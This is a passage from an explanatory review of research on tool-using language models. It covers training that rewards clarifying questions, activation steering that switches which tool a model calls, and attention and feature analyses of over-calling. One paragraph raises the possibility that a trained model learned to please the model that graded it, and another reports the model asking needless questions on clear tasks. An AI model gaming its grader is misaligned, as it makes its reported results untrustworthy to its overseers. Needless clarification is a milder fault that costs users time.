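The trained model also asked more when it didn't need to. On a separate set of agent tasks, it asked for clarification on about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. The reported rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight of them and that the drop was three tasks. Still, the training rewards give a good reason to expect a drop. Every training question had something missing, and an answer before the last turn lost two points even if it was right, so training never rewarded the model for answering a clear question straight away.

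Training meant to teach clarification also raised the small model's accuracy on complete medical exam questions, where there was nothing to ask about, from 65.3% to 93.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 91.8% in the same test. This surprising gain calls for caution because the same larger model gave the rewards and graded the tests. The small model may partly have learned to produce answers that the grader scores highly. Zhao and colleagues report that other graders mostly agreed about which final answers were correct, which makes this less likely but doesn't explain the size of the gain.

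The method could carry over to tools if the checklist included the user's goal. For the Apple request, asking whether the user wanted the share price, the news or the note would earn the full reward. But the experiments covered only question answering, where a premature answer is wrong but doesn't send or delete anything.

### Rewarding information about the goal

The small question-asking model that Deng and colleagues trained on retail tasks had a different reward. It needs no checklist, only a written statement of what the user really wants. The reward measures how much more predictable that statement becomes once the user has answered:

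reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the number of tokens in the statement of the goal, and P is the probability that the small model assigns to that statement. Dividing by L keeps long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. If the model gives each token of the goal a probability of 0.2 before the question and 0.3 after the answer, the reward is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. During training the average reached about 0.15, so a typical exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable.

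If the model asks nothing, the two probabilities are the same and the reward is zero. A question that brings in irrelevant material can make the goal less predictable and earn a negative reward, so not asking is better when the conversation already contains enough information. Zhao and colleagues' model, by contrast, lost two points whenever it answered early. This difference probably helps explain why Deng and colleagues' model asked less after training, while Zhao and colleagues' model asked more.

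The trained model also helped agents other than the one used in its training. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, at 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model more than four times its size brought no benefit; average success with it was 23.0%. The results varied between agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained and untrained models raised success by almost the same amount (6.4 and 6.3 percentage points), but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task and the untrained one asked 2.7.

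Deng and colleagues also tried leaving out the second half of the formula, so that the reward was just the probability of the goal after the answer. Success with their main agent fell from 17.8% to 12.8%, and they conclude that the comparison with the earlier probability is essential. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their training method, which scores each candidate question against other candidates for the same conversation. The earlier probability is identical for all of those candidates, so subtracting it shouldn't change how they rank. Either the two training runs differed in some other way or results vary a lot from run to run. If results vary that much, the main gain, from 15.4% to 17.8%, is also less certain than it looks.

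The reward has no term for the user's time. A question that makes the goal even slightly more predictable scores better than asking nothing, even if the agent would have done the right thing anyway. A developer could subtract a fixed amount for each question, but the reward would still ignore the consequences of a mistake.

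## Redirecting the choice by changing the model's hidden state

Researchers can also redirect a model's choice by editing its hidden state while it processes a request, a method they call steering. This leaves the model's prompt, tool list and training unchanged. Wu and colleagues, who devised the Apple request, used steering to switch models from one tool to another. The method needs access to the numbers inside the model, so researchers can use it on open models they run themselves, but customers of a commercial service can't.

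### How steering works

The researchers write two or three example requests for each tool, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for the weather tool. They run each example through the model with the full tool list and record the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes a tool's name. The average of the hidden states for a tool's examples is its tool vector.

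Subtracting the vector of tool A from that of tool B gives a direction from A to B. To steer a new request from A to B, the researchers scale this difference and add it to the request's hidden state:

h′ = h + α × (v_B − v_A)

Here h is the hidden state before the edit, v_A and v_B are the tool vectors, and α sets the strength of the edit. The main experiment used α = 0.7. The researchers made the edit once, at the last layer, and then let the model write the tool name and arguments.

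Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vector for `calculate` is (8, 2) and the vector for `create_note` is (2, 6). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−6, 4). A request for a sum has the hidden state (7, 2), which is 1 away from `calculate`. With α at 0.7, the edit adds (−4.2, 2.8) and moves the state to (2.8, 4.8). That point is 5.9 away from `calculate` and 1.4 away from `create_note`. If the model picked the nearest tool vector, it would now choose `create_note`.

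With α at 0.3, the state would move only to (5.2, 3.2), which is still closer to `calculate`, so the choice wouldn't change. Real models behave similarly. In an easier test on 20 pairs of tools, eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters changed their choice on none of the pairs at a strength of 0.3 and on 85–100% of them at 0.7. Raising the strength to 3.0 did no harm.

The direction of the edit matters as well as its size. When the researchers added a random vector of the same length to three of the models, at most 3 of 210 calls named the target tool.

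### How often the choice changes

The main experiment used a list of 15 tools. Steering each tool's request toward each of the other 14 gives 210 ordered pairs. The researchers built the tool vectors from two requests per tool and tested them on a third, held-out request.

| Model | Whole name matched | First token matched | Named the target without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 83% | 0.5% |
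| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 88% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 81% | 0% |

The second column uses full-name scoring. The third uses first-token scoring, which can't tell `get_news` from `get_stock_price`.

The 210 pairs provide less information than 210 independent pairs would, because each request and each target appears 14 times. When the researchers accounted for the choice of requests and tools, the margin of error grew to about 20 percentage points either way. For Gemma 3 4B, the range is 35% to 77%. The experiment is strong evidence that steering works, but it provides only weak evidence that some of these models are easier to steer than others.

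The rates also depend on which examples go into the vectors. With a different request held out for testing, Gemma 3 4B's full-name rate was 38% or 50% instead of 57%, and Qwen 3 4B's was 55% or 67% instead of 71%. On Gemma 3 4B, drawing two examples per tool at random from a pool of eight produced an average of 96 switches, compared with 119 for the main experiment's two examples, which had typical, clear wording. The main results are therefore closer to what a developer would get from carefully chosen examples than from any two requests.

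Very small models respond poorly to steering. Gemma 3 270M named the target 7% of the time with or without steering, about what chance would give with 15 tools, and Gemma 3 1B reached 31%. Models without instruction training were also harder to steer. The untuned version of Gemma 3 4B switched tools on 27% of the pairs, about half the rate of the tuned version.

### Tools whose names begin the same way

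Much of the difference between the two scores comes from the four tools whose names begin with "get". An edit at the last layer affects only the next token. Steering a request for a sum toward `get_directions` can make the model write "get", but the model then completes the name without the edit and may well write `get_stock_price`. Across the eight models, the full-name rate was 11–20% when the target was one of these four tools and 71–99% when it was any other tool.

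This limits how well the method can do on the list. Twelve of the 210 pairs run from one `get_` tool to another. Steering can't help there, because the model was going to write "get" anyway and then finishes the name as the request suggests. Another 44 pairs start from one of the other 11 tools and target a `get_` tool. Each of those 11 requests leads to only one completion of "get", so at most 11 of the 44 pairs can succeed. That leaves

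210 − 12 − 33 = 165 possible switches, or 79%

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B each made 163, almost the maximum. Gemma 3 4B made 118, so shared names explain only part of its failures.

Renaming the tools so that each name began differently raised the full-name rate from 57% to 89% on Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% on Qwen 3 4B and from 60% to 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. Giving all the names the same beginning nearly eliminated switching. When the researchers named the tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and gave each a description, at most 2 of the 210 pairs switched on any of seven models, compared with 187 to 209 for readable names in the same set-up.

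Tool names in real lists often begin the same way, partly because developers follow advice such as Anthropic's to put the service's name first. Wu and colleagues tested steering on 30 pairs of tools from ToolBench, a collection of real APIs. The three tools from each field share a first token. Steering from one field to another produced some tool from the right field in 25 to 30 cases, depending on the model, but the exact tool in only 8 to 12. Steering between tools in the same field never worked. A developer could have similar trouble steering between `slack_send_message` and `slack_create_reminder`.

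On airline tools from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Gemma 3 4B wrote the right first token of the tool name in 92% of 50 pairs but the right full name in 70%. The gap can be wider on long lists; with 150 tools, three models scored 90–100% by first token but 20–25% by full name.

### Steering the ambiguous requests

In these tests each request clearly called for one tool. Wu and colleagues also steered six ambiguous requests toward 18 plausible targets. Gemma 3 4B's responses were:

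| Request | Steered toward | Tool named | Switched to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me plan my trip to Paris" | `book_flight` | `book_flight` | Yes |
| | `get_directions` | `book_flight` | No |
| | `search` | `search` | Yes |
| "I need to prepare for my meeting" | `schedule` | `schedule` | Yes |
| | `create_note` | `create_note` | Yes |
| | `send_email` | `create_note` | No |
| "What should I know about Tokyo?" | `search` | `search` | Yes |
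| | `get_news` | `search` | No |
| | `translate` | `translate` | Yes |
| "Help me with dinner tonight" | `search` | `search` | Yes |
| | `get_directions` | `get_weather` | No |
| "How much will my vacation cost?" | `calculate` | `calculate` | Yes |
| | `convert_currency` | `convert_currency` | Yes |
| | `book_flight` | `book_flight` | Yes |
| | `search` | `search` | Yes |
| "Keep track of Apple for me" | `get_stock_price` | `get_news` | No |
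| | `create_note` | `create_note` | Yes |
| | `get_news` | `search` | No |

The model named the target tool in 12 of the 18 trials (67%). It named all four targets for the vacation request, but only the note tool for the Apple request. The tool names probably explain much of this difference. All five trials that targeted a `get_` tool failed, while 12 of the other 13 succeeded. Two of the three Apple targets begin with `get_`, and none of the vacation targets do.

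First-token scoring would raise the total to 14, because it would count the trial in which the researchers aimed for the share price and the model chose the news. An earlier version of the paper reported 100% for this model on eight ambiguous requests, so readers may see a much higher figure than the current one.

Some of the 12 successes did not require steering, because steering a model toward the tool it would have chosen anyway changes nothing. In four of the 18 trials, the model's answer without steering already began with the right token, so at least eight of the 12 successes were real changes.

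The paper's main results are 71% for Gemma 3 4B on ambiguous requests and 64–80% across the eight models. The 71% must use a denominator other than 18, because 12 successes out of 18 would be 67% and 13 would be 72%. It probably excludes trials in which the model would have named the target anyway.

Both percentages for Gemma 3 4B are higher than its 56% on clear requests, but this doesn't show that ambiguity makes steering easier. The 18 trials share only six requests, and even if each trial is treated as independent, a rate of 67% has a margin of error from about 44% to 84%. The ambiguous requests also had plausible targets, whereas the main experiment included switches such as sending "Set alarm for 7am" to a share-price tool. A fair test would steer both kinds of request toward the same tools, with equally plausible targets, and would need many more requests.

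A successful switch also doesn't mean the user would be happy with it, because the researchers chose the target tool and nobody specified what the imagined user wanted. A real product would first need a way to determine that the person asking about Apple wants a note. A developer who knew that could remove the other tools or write `create_note` into the start of the call, without changing the hidden state. Steering is more useful here as an experiment, because it shows that editing the hidden state just before the tool name can change which reading of an ambiguous request the model acts on.

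An ambiguous request also leaves it unclear which tool's vector to subtract. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by subtracting the average of all 15 tool vectors from the target's vector. On three models, the resulting direction produced 68–80% as many switches as the standard one. It would be a reasonable fallback when a request has no obvious first tool, although the researchers tested it only on clear requests.

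### What makes a choice harder to move

Ambiguity does cause problems when it is in the requests used to build the tool vectors. Wu and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from several kinds of request and steered 30 pairs with each. These trials gave higher rates than the main experiment, so the differences between rows are more informative than the totals.

| Examples used for the tool vectors | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
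|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Paraphrases | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| Different cities and other details | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Abbreviations, such as "AAPL px" | 19 | 24 | 18 |
| Indirect requests | 21 | 25 | 17 |
| Ambiguous requests | 12 | 15 | 17 |

The ambiguous examples included "Put something on." and "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" A likely explanation is that such requests leave the hidden state somewhere between several tools, which makes the difference between two tool vectors smaller or less precise. In the two-number example, suppose ambiguous examples put the vector for `create_note` at (5, 4) instead of (2, 6). The edit then moves the request only to (4.9, 3.4), which is still closer to `calculate` than to a clear request for a note.

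Real requests taken from a log could therefore make poor examples unless someone selects the ones that clearly call for a single tool. Once built, the vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 pairs on two 4-billion-parameter models after the researchers added or removed five tools. Vectors built from English examples also worked on requests in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish, switching 9 or 10 of 10 pairs in each language on three models.

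Steering can fail when a request is very specific. Given "Calculate 15 * 37", a model sometimes still chose `calculate` when the researchers steered it toward another tool. Steering toward `translate` did work on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which then tried to translate the arithmetic problem.

Similar tools are harder to switch between. In four trials per pair on the same three models, steering from `send_email` to `send_message` failed every time, while steering from `get_weather` to `fetch_weather` succeeded in two of the four trials on each model. The email pair shares the token "send", which may explain its failure as much as the tools' similarity does. Steering from `book_flight` to `cancel_flight` succeeded in all four trials on Gemma and Qwen.

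A larger test used 995 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten candidate tools for each. The researchers steered each choice from the right tool to another candidate picked at random, and 64–68% switched. Steering worked less often when the two tools' vectors were more similar. The least similar third of pairs switched 67–84% of the time, and the most similar third 47–57%. On ten closely related sports tools from ToolBench, however, Gemma 3 4B never switched.

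The method changes which tool the model calls but not the value of a particular argument. When the researchers tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool, all 30 attempts failed. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the tools form a fixed list, while the arguments depend on the request. But they edited only the last position of the prompt, and editing the position where the model writes the city might work better. They also haven't tested steering inside a long agent task, where earlier results take up much of the prompt.

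### Steering whether to call a tool

Before choosing between tools, a model has to decide whether to call one at all, and steering can change this decision too. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that often answered in words when they needed a tool. Given one request that needed a tool and one that didn't, a simple classifier reading a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B ranked the first higher 99.96% of the time. Yet the model made no call in more than 80% of the cases where the classifier detected the need for one.

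The researchers' remedy, the Activation Steering Adapter (ASA), edits the hidden state once at that middle layer. One small classifier assigns the request to a field, such as code, mathematics, search or translation. A second estimates p, the probability that the request needs a tool. The edit is then

h′ = h + g × α × (v_field + β × v_all)

Both vectors point from the average hidden state of requests that don't need a tool to the average of those that do. v_field uses only requests from one field, while v_all uses requests from all fields. The researchers scale both to length 1, and β sets how much v_all contributes. The gate g is +1 when p is above a threshold τ, −1 when p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between. If τ were 0.8, the system would encourage a call when p is above 0.8, discourage one when p is below 0.2, and otherwise make no change.

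The gate matters because always adding the vector would also make unneeded calls more likely. On MTU-Bench, a benchmark of tool use, ASA raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.50. F1 combines the share of needed calls that the model makes with the share of its calls that were needed, and 1 is perfect. The share of requests that wrongly triggered a call fell from 15% to 5%. These are large gains for an addition of about 20 kilobytes, but the original F1 score was low, and a model that scores 0.50 would still be too unreliable for most products.

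*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a single direction in a model's hidden state is enough to control how often the model calls tools. As the steering strength increased, the call rate rose steadily from near 0% to over 90%, and the calls remained well formed. The added calls were for questions the model couldn't answer from its own knowledge. With working tools, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 0.29 to 0.56. The direction also worked for tools that weren't used to derive it, and it didn't favour any particular tool.

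That last result suggests that a developer can change whether a model calls a tool without much affecting which one it picks. This would help little with the Apple request, because the model would be more likely to call a tool but no better at choosing between the share price, the news and the note. ASA could have the same effect. The request almost certainly needs a tool, so p would be high and the gate would make a call more likely, however unclear the user's goal was to the model.

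Encouraging the model to call tools does little harm when the tools only look things up, but in the earlier example of replying to Dana, it could lead the model to send an email that the user wanted to check first.

Discouraging calls doesn't necessarily produce clarifying questions, since a model that makes no call may answer or decline instead. To get more questions, a researcher would need to find a direction by comparing examples of the model asking with examples of it acting on similar requests. That direction might still make the model ask more needless questions, so the researcher would also have to test it on requests that need no clarification.

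## How the choice of tool is represented inside the model

Steering shows that editing a model's hidden state can change which tool it calls, but it doesn't show what the edit changed. Each tool vector is an average over requests for one tool, so the difference between two vectors could reflect the topics of the requests, the names the model is about to write, or the choice of tool itself. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities, starting with what can be read from the unedited hidden state.

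### Reading the tool from the hidden state

A readout compares the hidden state for a new request with every tool vector and predicts the tool whose vector is most similar. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers tested the readout on single-turn requests from BFCL, excluding each request when computing the vectors they compared it with. With about four candidate tools per request, a random guess would be right roughly 29% of the time.

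| Model | Wrote the right tool | Readout found the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |
| Text encoder that sees only the request | – | 81% |

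The four base models, which had not yet had instruction training, rarely wrote a correct tool call, yet their hidden states usually indicated the right tool. In an earlier abstract, Wu and colleagues took this to suggest that pretraining forms the representation of the tool and that instruction training later connects it to the output.

The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. A text encoder, a small program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, found the right tool 81% of the time even though it was not given the tool list. The readout compares a new request with past requests for each tool, and a weather question resembles other weather questions whether or not the model has chosen a weather tool. The current version of the paper acknowledges that the readout may only reflect what the request is about, and it does not establish which stage of training produces the ability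 to choose.

Not all base models show the gap between reading and writing, either. The researchers wrote the start of the call for three of them, in case the models were failing only at the format. This didn't help the two Gemma models, which still got at most 2% right. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote the right tool 58% of the time on its own and 80% when given the start of the call.

In the instruction-tuned models, the readout did worse than the model's own answers, so the nearest tool vector misses information that the model uses. On MetaTool, where the ten candidates resemble one another, the readout picked the right tool 72% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, 43% for Qwen 3 4B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 75% for the text encoder. When the researchers used the readout to override the tool choices of five models during 20 airline tasks, success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage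 points. None of those changes is statistically significant with so few tasks, but they give no reason to prefer the readout's choices to the model's.

### Separating the tool from the topic

A small experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the hidden state depends on which tools are available as well as on the request. They deleted the tool that each of 15 requests called for, which led to 35 cases across three models in which the model named another tool from the list. The readout identified the replacement in 22 of these cases from the hidden state after the deletion, but in only 7 from the state before it. The request was the same both times, so a text encoder that saw only the request would have given the same answer twice.

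Another test shuffled the tools' names but kept their descriptions, so the name `translate` might belong to the tool for playing music. In five of seven models, steering toward a tool produced its shuffled name rather than the name that would normally fit its function. The vectors in those models evidently reflected the pairing in the prompt, not just the usual association between a kind of request and a name.

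The airline tools from τ-bench allow a stricter control for topic, because every request concerns flights and bookings. The researchers trained a classifier on hidden states from real conversations, recorded just before the model named a tool. It predicted the correct tool from among five to nine 61–89% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the most common tool would have been right at most 27–57% of the time. When the researchers replaced the tools' names with labels such as `act_A`, a classifier trained on one assignment of labels did just as well after they reassigned them, so it wasn't relying on the names.

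This classifier could still be detecting the user's goal rather than the choice of tool, since a conversation about cancelling a flight differs in content from one about adding a bag. Steering provides better evidence because it changes the tool call itself. Among 25 pairs of airline-specific tools, steering made Gemma 3 4B produce the target tool's full name in 13 and Qwen 3 4B in 11. These rates are lower than those for all the airline pairs, and the test requests were also used to compute the vectors. But a direction that represented only the general topic of air travel couldn't have switched the model between tools in any of these pairs.

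### Separating the choice from the name

Steering might also work just by making the target tool's name more likely. The model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final hidden state by each row to get that token's score. Moving the hidden state along the row for "translate" therefore raises the score of "translate" without involving a choice of tool.

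To test this, Wu and colleagues built an output direction for each pair of tools by subtracting the row for one tool's first token from the row for the other's. They compared it with the steering direction at several layers, using edits of equal size and a list in which every tool name began differently. They also tested the steering direction after removing its component along the output direction. The table shows how many of 210 pairs switched.

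| Model and layer | Steering direction | Steering direction without the output part | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, the output direction switched the choice in every pair, and the steering direction did almost nothing without its output part. This was more or less inevitable, because the only step left is to compute the scores, so an edit there can change the choice only by changing them.

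At the middle layers, the steering direction switched more pairs than the output direction did, and removing the output part made little difference. In a stricter test on the original list, the researchers removed the output directions of all 15 tools, and 92–100% of the switches at the middle layers remained.

The steering direction's advantage is confined to a fairly narrow range of layers. On Gemma 3 4B, it switched only 6 pairs at layer 16, and by layer 23 the output direction switched more pairs (203 to 170). The researchers chose the middle layers in the table because the advantage was largest there, which could exaggerate it. But when they tested other requests at the same layers, the steering direction still did better on all three models.

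The edit in the middle layers must therefore change something that later layers turn into a tool's name. That could be the function the user needs, or the name itself, stored in a form that later layers convert into a score. These experiments rule out a direct boost to the name's score at that depth, but they don't show which of the two kinds of information the edit changes.

The earlier abstract by Wu and colleagues located nearly all the steering effect in the output layer. It reported that a vector along that layer's row for the target's first token switched the choice in 93–100% of cases, while the rest of the steering direction had almost no effect. This suggested that steering does little more than raise one token's score. The current version reports much the same result at the last layer but adds a comparison across layers, which changes that conclusion.

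Even the last-layer result needs care, because the part along the target's row makes up only 7–17% of the steering direction's length and reached a switching rate of 93–100% only when the researchers stretched it to the full length. At its natural size, it switched at most 7% of 30 pairs on three instruction-tuned models. The rest of the direction switched at most 17%, but the two together switched 77–97%. This is probably because the rest includes a push away from the original tool's name, so one part raises the target's score while the other lowers the original tool's.

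### Copying the choice from one request to another

Steering adds a vector built from averages, and the model might never produce anything like it on its own. Activation patching avoids this problem by using differences that the model does produce. Wu and colleagues took two requests of equal length that called for different tools and recorded the hidden state at the last position of each. They added the difference between the two states to the first request's state and measured how far the scores moved toward those of the second request.

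They repeated this with only the part of the difference along the steering direction, and again with only the remainder. On Qwen 3 4B at layer 24, the full difference closed 70% of the gap between the two tools' scores. The part along the steering direction closed 52%, about three quarters as much. The remainder closed 24%, and a random vector closed less than 1%.

That share varied widely. At the 29 layers across five models where the full patch closed at least a fifth of the gap, the part along the steering direction had 30–84% of the full patch's effect, and the remainder had 17–49%. The model's own states differ along the steering direction when it prefers different tools, so steering is hard to dismiss as an artificial disturbance. But a single direction misses much of the difference, especially at some layers.

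Patching smaller parts of the network gives a rough idea of where the preference forms. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, patching had the largest effect at the words of the request. About two thirds of the way through the network, it had the largest effect at the last position, in the output of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other positions. Replacing that output at one layer restored 44% of the gap in Gemma and 41% in Qwen 3 4B. This fits a process in which the model first interprets the request and then brings the result to the position where it will write the tool's name.

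In Gemma, two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in the middle of the network had much larger effects than any other component. In Qwen, no component stood out as much. The researchers say these components carry the preference, but don't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

### Tools that the vectors can't separate

Steering a model from one tool to a near-synonym often fails, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the tools' vectors being nearly parallel. On Gemma 3 4B, the vectors for `get_weather` and `fetch_weather` had a similarity of 0.997, and those for `send_email` and `send_message` had a similarity of 0.960. The similarity was 0.915 for `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`, which were easy to switch between.

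High similarity doesn't explain all the failures. On Qwen 3 4B, the email pair scored only 0.894 and still never switched, while the search and news tools scored 0.941 and always did. A shared first word in the tools' names seems to matter too. On Gemma, three very similar pairs whose names begin with different words, such as `search_web` and `lookup_online`, switched in half of their trials, while `play_song` and `play_track` never switched, just like the email pair.

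A similarity of 0.96 is meaningful only in comparison with other pairs from the same model and tool list. In a separate test with 200 tools, the average similarity between two tool vectors was 0.960 on Gemma, the same as for the email pair, and 0.792 on Qwen. All the hidden states come from prompts with the same long tool list, which makes them alike regardless of the tool.

On ToolBench, Wu and colleagues tested whether the steering direction carried information about a particular tool or only about its field, such as finance. They built a cruder direction from the averages of whole fields and found that both directions led the model to the exact target tool in the same cases. They conclude that the steering direction carries information about the field but not the particular tool.

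That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The edit affects only the first token, which the tools in a field share. Two directions that both produce "finance" will therefore lead to the same completed name, even if one contains detailed information about a particular finance tool. The researchers' own classifiers suggest that the hidden state does contain finer detail. On BFCL, a classifier perfectly distinguished three film tools, including two versions of `FindMovies`, on four models. This is weak evidence because there were only 13 test requests, but the airline results support the same conclusion. The steering failures therefore don't show that the model can't tell such tools apart.

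### Gradual changes and sudden switches

Wu and colleagues also moved the hidden state step by step from one tool toward another, for four pairs of tools on three models. The hidden state's similarity to each tool's vector changed smoothly, but the tool the model named switched abruptly, at a point that depended on the pair and the model.

The abrupt change could come entirely from the last step rather than from a sudden decision inside the model, because the models in this experiment always wrote the most likely token. If the probability of `create_note` rises gradually from 1% to 99% while that of `get_stock_price` falls from 99% to 1%, the output stays `get_stock_price` until the two cross at 50%, then switches to `create_note`.

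The sudden switch therefore doesn't show how much doubt there was beforehand. If the Apple request leaves the share-price tool at 51% and the note tool at 49%, the call looks just as definite as it would at 99% to 1%. The smooth similarities don't measure doubt directly either, because they are angles between lists of numbers, not probabilities. A request can be close to two tool vectors because it mentions two topics, even if only one tool makes sense. Wu and colleagues do find that errors are more likely when the gap between the two closest vectors is small, so the gap is a useful warning sign even though it shouldn't be read as the model's confidence.

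Tool vectors built from ambiguous examples steered poorly, but they still let the readout identify the right tool in 25 or 26 of 30 trials on each of three models. A vector can distinguish between tools without accurately capturing how far, or in which direction, the hidden state has to move.

### When the arguments fit but the tool doesn't

A model may also call a tool because the request supplies a value for every field the tool requires. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural alignment bias. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only available tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool has fields for a game title and a region, and the request provides both. The model should say that it can't help, but it often calls the tool anyway.

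The researchers built a dataset of 5,050 such mismatches and tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When requests were paired with random tools, the models called the tool at most 0.16% of the time. When the tool's fields fitted the request, the rate was 10.5–41.9%. It rose to a maximum of about 90% as the researchers added details to the requests and matching fields to the tools.

To check that the fields were responsible, they changed one field at a time and kept the request the same. When they replaced a field that fitted the request with one that didn't, wrong calls fell by 58% on Qwen3-8B and 83% on Watt-Tool-8B, a model trained for tool use. Wrong calls also fell when they removed a field or added one that the request couldn't fill. This supports the suggestion that models in *AgentAbstain* handled missing parameters better than vague instructions because an empty field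 makes a call less likely.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much each attention connection pushed the model toward calling the tool or refusing, and compared each case with a version in which they had changed either the tool's purpose or its fields. They found one group of connections that responded to a mismatch in purpose and discouraged the call, and another that responded to matching fields and encouraged it. The first group was weaker and the second stronger when the model wrongly called the tool than when it correctly refused.

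When the researchers strengthened the first group of connections and weakened the second, the model made fewer errors on tools they hadn't used to find those connections. The table shows the share of requests that led to a wrong call. Every column of figures except the first comes from the version with four added fields.

| Model | No added fields | Four added fields | With an instruction to refuse | With adjusted attention |
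|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4% | 82.4% | 66.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 91.0% | 65.7% | 21.2% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 11.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7% | 39.5% | 38.1% | 12.7% |

The instruction to refuse when no suitable tool was available helped the Qwen models somewhat and the other two hardly at all. Adjusting the attention worked much better and changed accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by at most four percentage points. However, the models had only one tool available at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how matching fields affect a choice among several. The Qwen models also ran without written reasoning in the main tests.

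### A built-in preference for calling

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure, in which a model calls a tool when it should ask for missing information. They tested six models on When2Call, a benchmark of when to use tools. The models made a call in 92–99% of cases that needed one, but held back in only 2–42% of cases that didn't. In one case, a model tried to play a song on Spotify although the user had named neither the song nor the device.

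The researchers read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model began its response. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were more active when the model then called a tool, and others when it asked the user for information. About five of these features predicted what the model would do almost as well as the full hidden state.

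Much of the information about whether the model will call a tool or ask a question is therefore present before the model writes any reasoning. The outcome might still change if the model reasons at length. The objection to Wu and colleagues' readout also applies here. A request with no song title looks incomplete, so a classifier that saw only the text might also predict that the model will ask a question.

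Shi and colleagues then asked what happens when the two kinds of features are equally active. They took m as the average activity of the "call" features minus that of the "ask" features, and fitted

P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

Here β is how strongly the difference affects the outcome, and β₀ is a constant preference for calling. Without this preference, β₀ would be 0 and a model with m = 0 would call half the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, which gives an 89% chance of a call at m = 0. The "ask" features had to lead by 0.53 before the chances were even. All six models had a preference for calling, and it persisted in 34 of 36 variations of the autoencoder.

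The meaning of m = 0 is open to question. The two groups contain different features, and nothing guarantees that equal activity represents equally strong evidence for calling and asking. Part of the constant might reflect how the researchers measured the features and not a bias in the model. To test whether it mattered, they added a vector that should cancel the constant, with the following results on three of the models:

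| Model and method | Called when needed | Held back when needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged | 96.5% | 37.6% | 69.9% |
| With an instruction to ask | 67.7% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| With the constant cancelled | 91.7% | 54.6% | 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, unchanged | 92.0% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| With an instruction to ask | 35.9% | 87.1% | 59.0% |
| With the constant cancelled | 89.9% | 45.8% | 70.1% |
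| Gemma 3 4B, unchanged | 99.2% | 5.6% | 57.1% |
| With an instruction to ask | 58.2% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| With the constant cancelled | 99.2% | 5.6% | 57.0% |

The instruction was to ask before acting when a request lacked necessary details. It made the models hold back far more often, including when they should have made a call. Cancelling the constant had a smaller effect and preserved most of the useful calls, though it did not help Gemma 3 4B and lowered the overall score of Gemma 3 1B. For a tool that sends payments, the instruction's extra caution might still be worth the needless questions.

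A constant preference for calling tools can't explain everything Liu and colleagues found. Their models almost never called a random tool, so any such preference took effect only when the tool looked usable. The two findings are compatible if matching fields have the most influence on whether a model makes a call and a general preference decides the close cases. No experiment has tested that combination, and the two teams used different models.

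### Directions that control a choice without describing it

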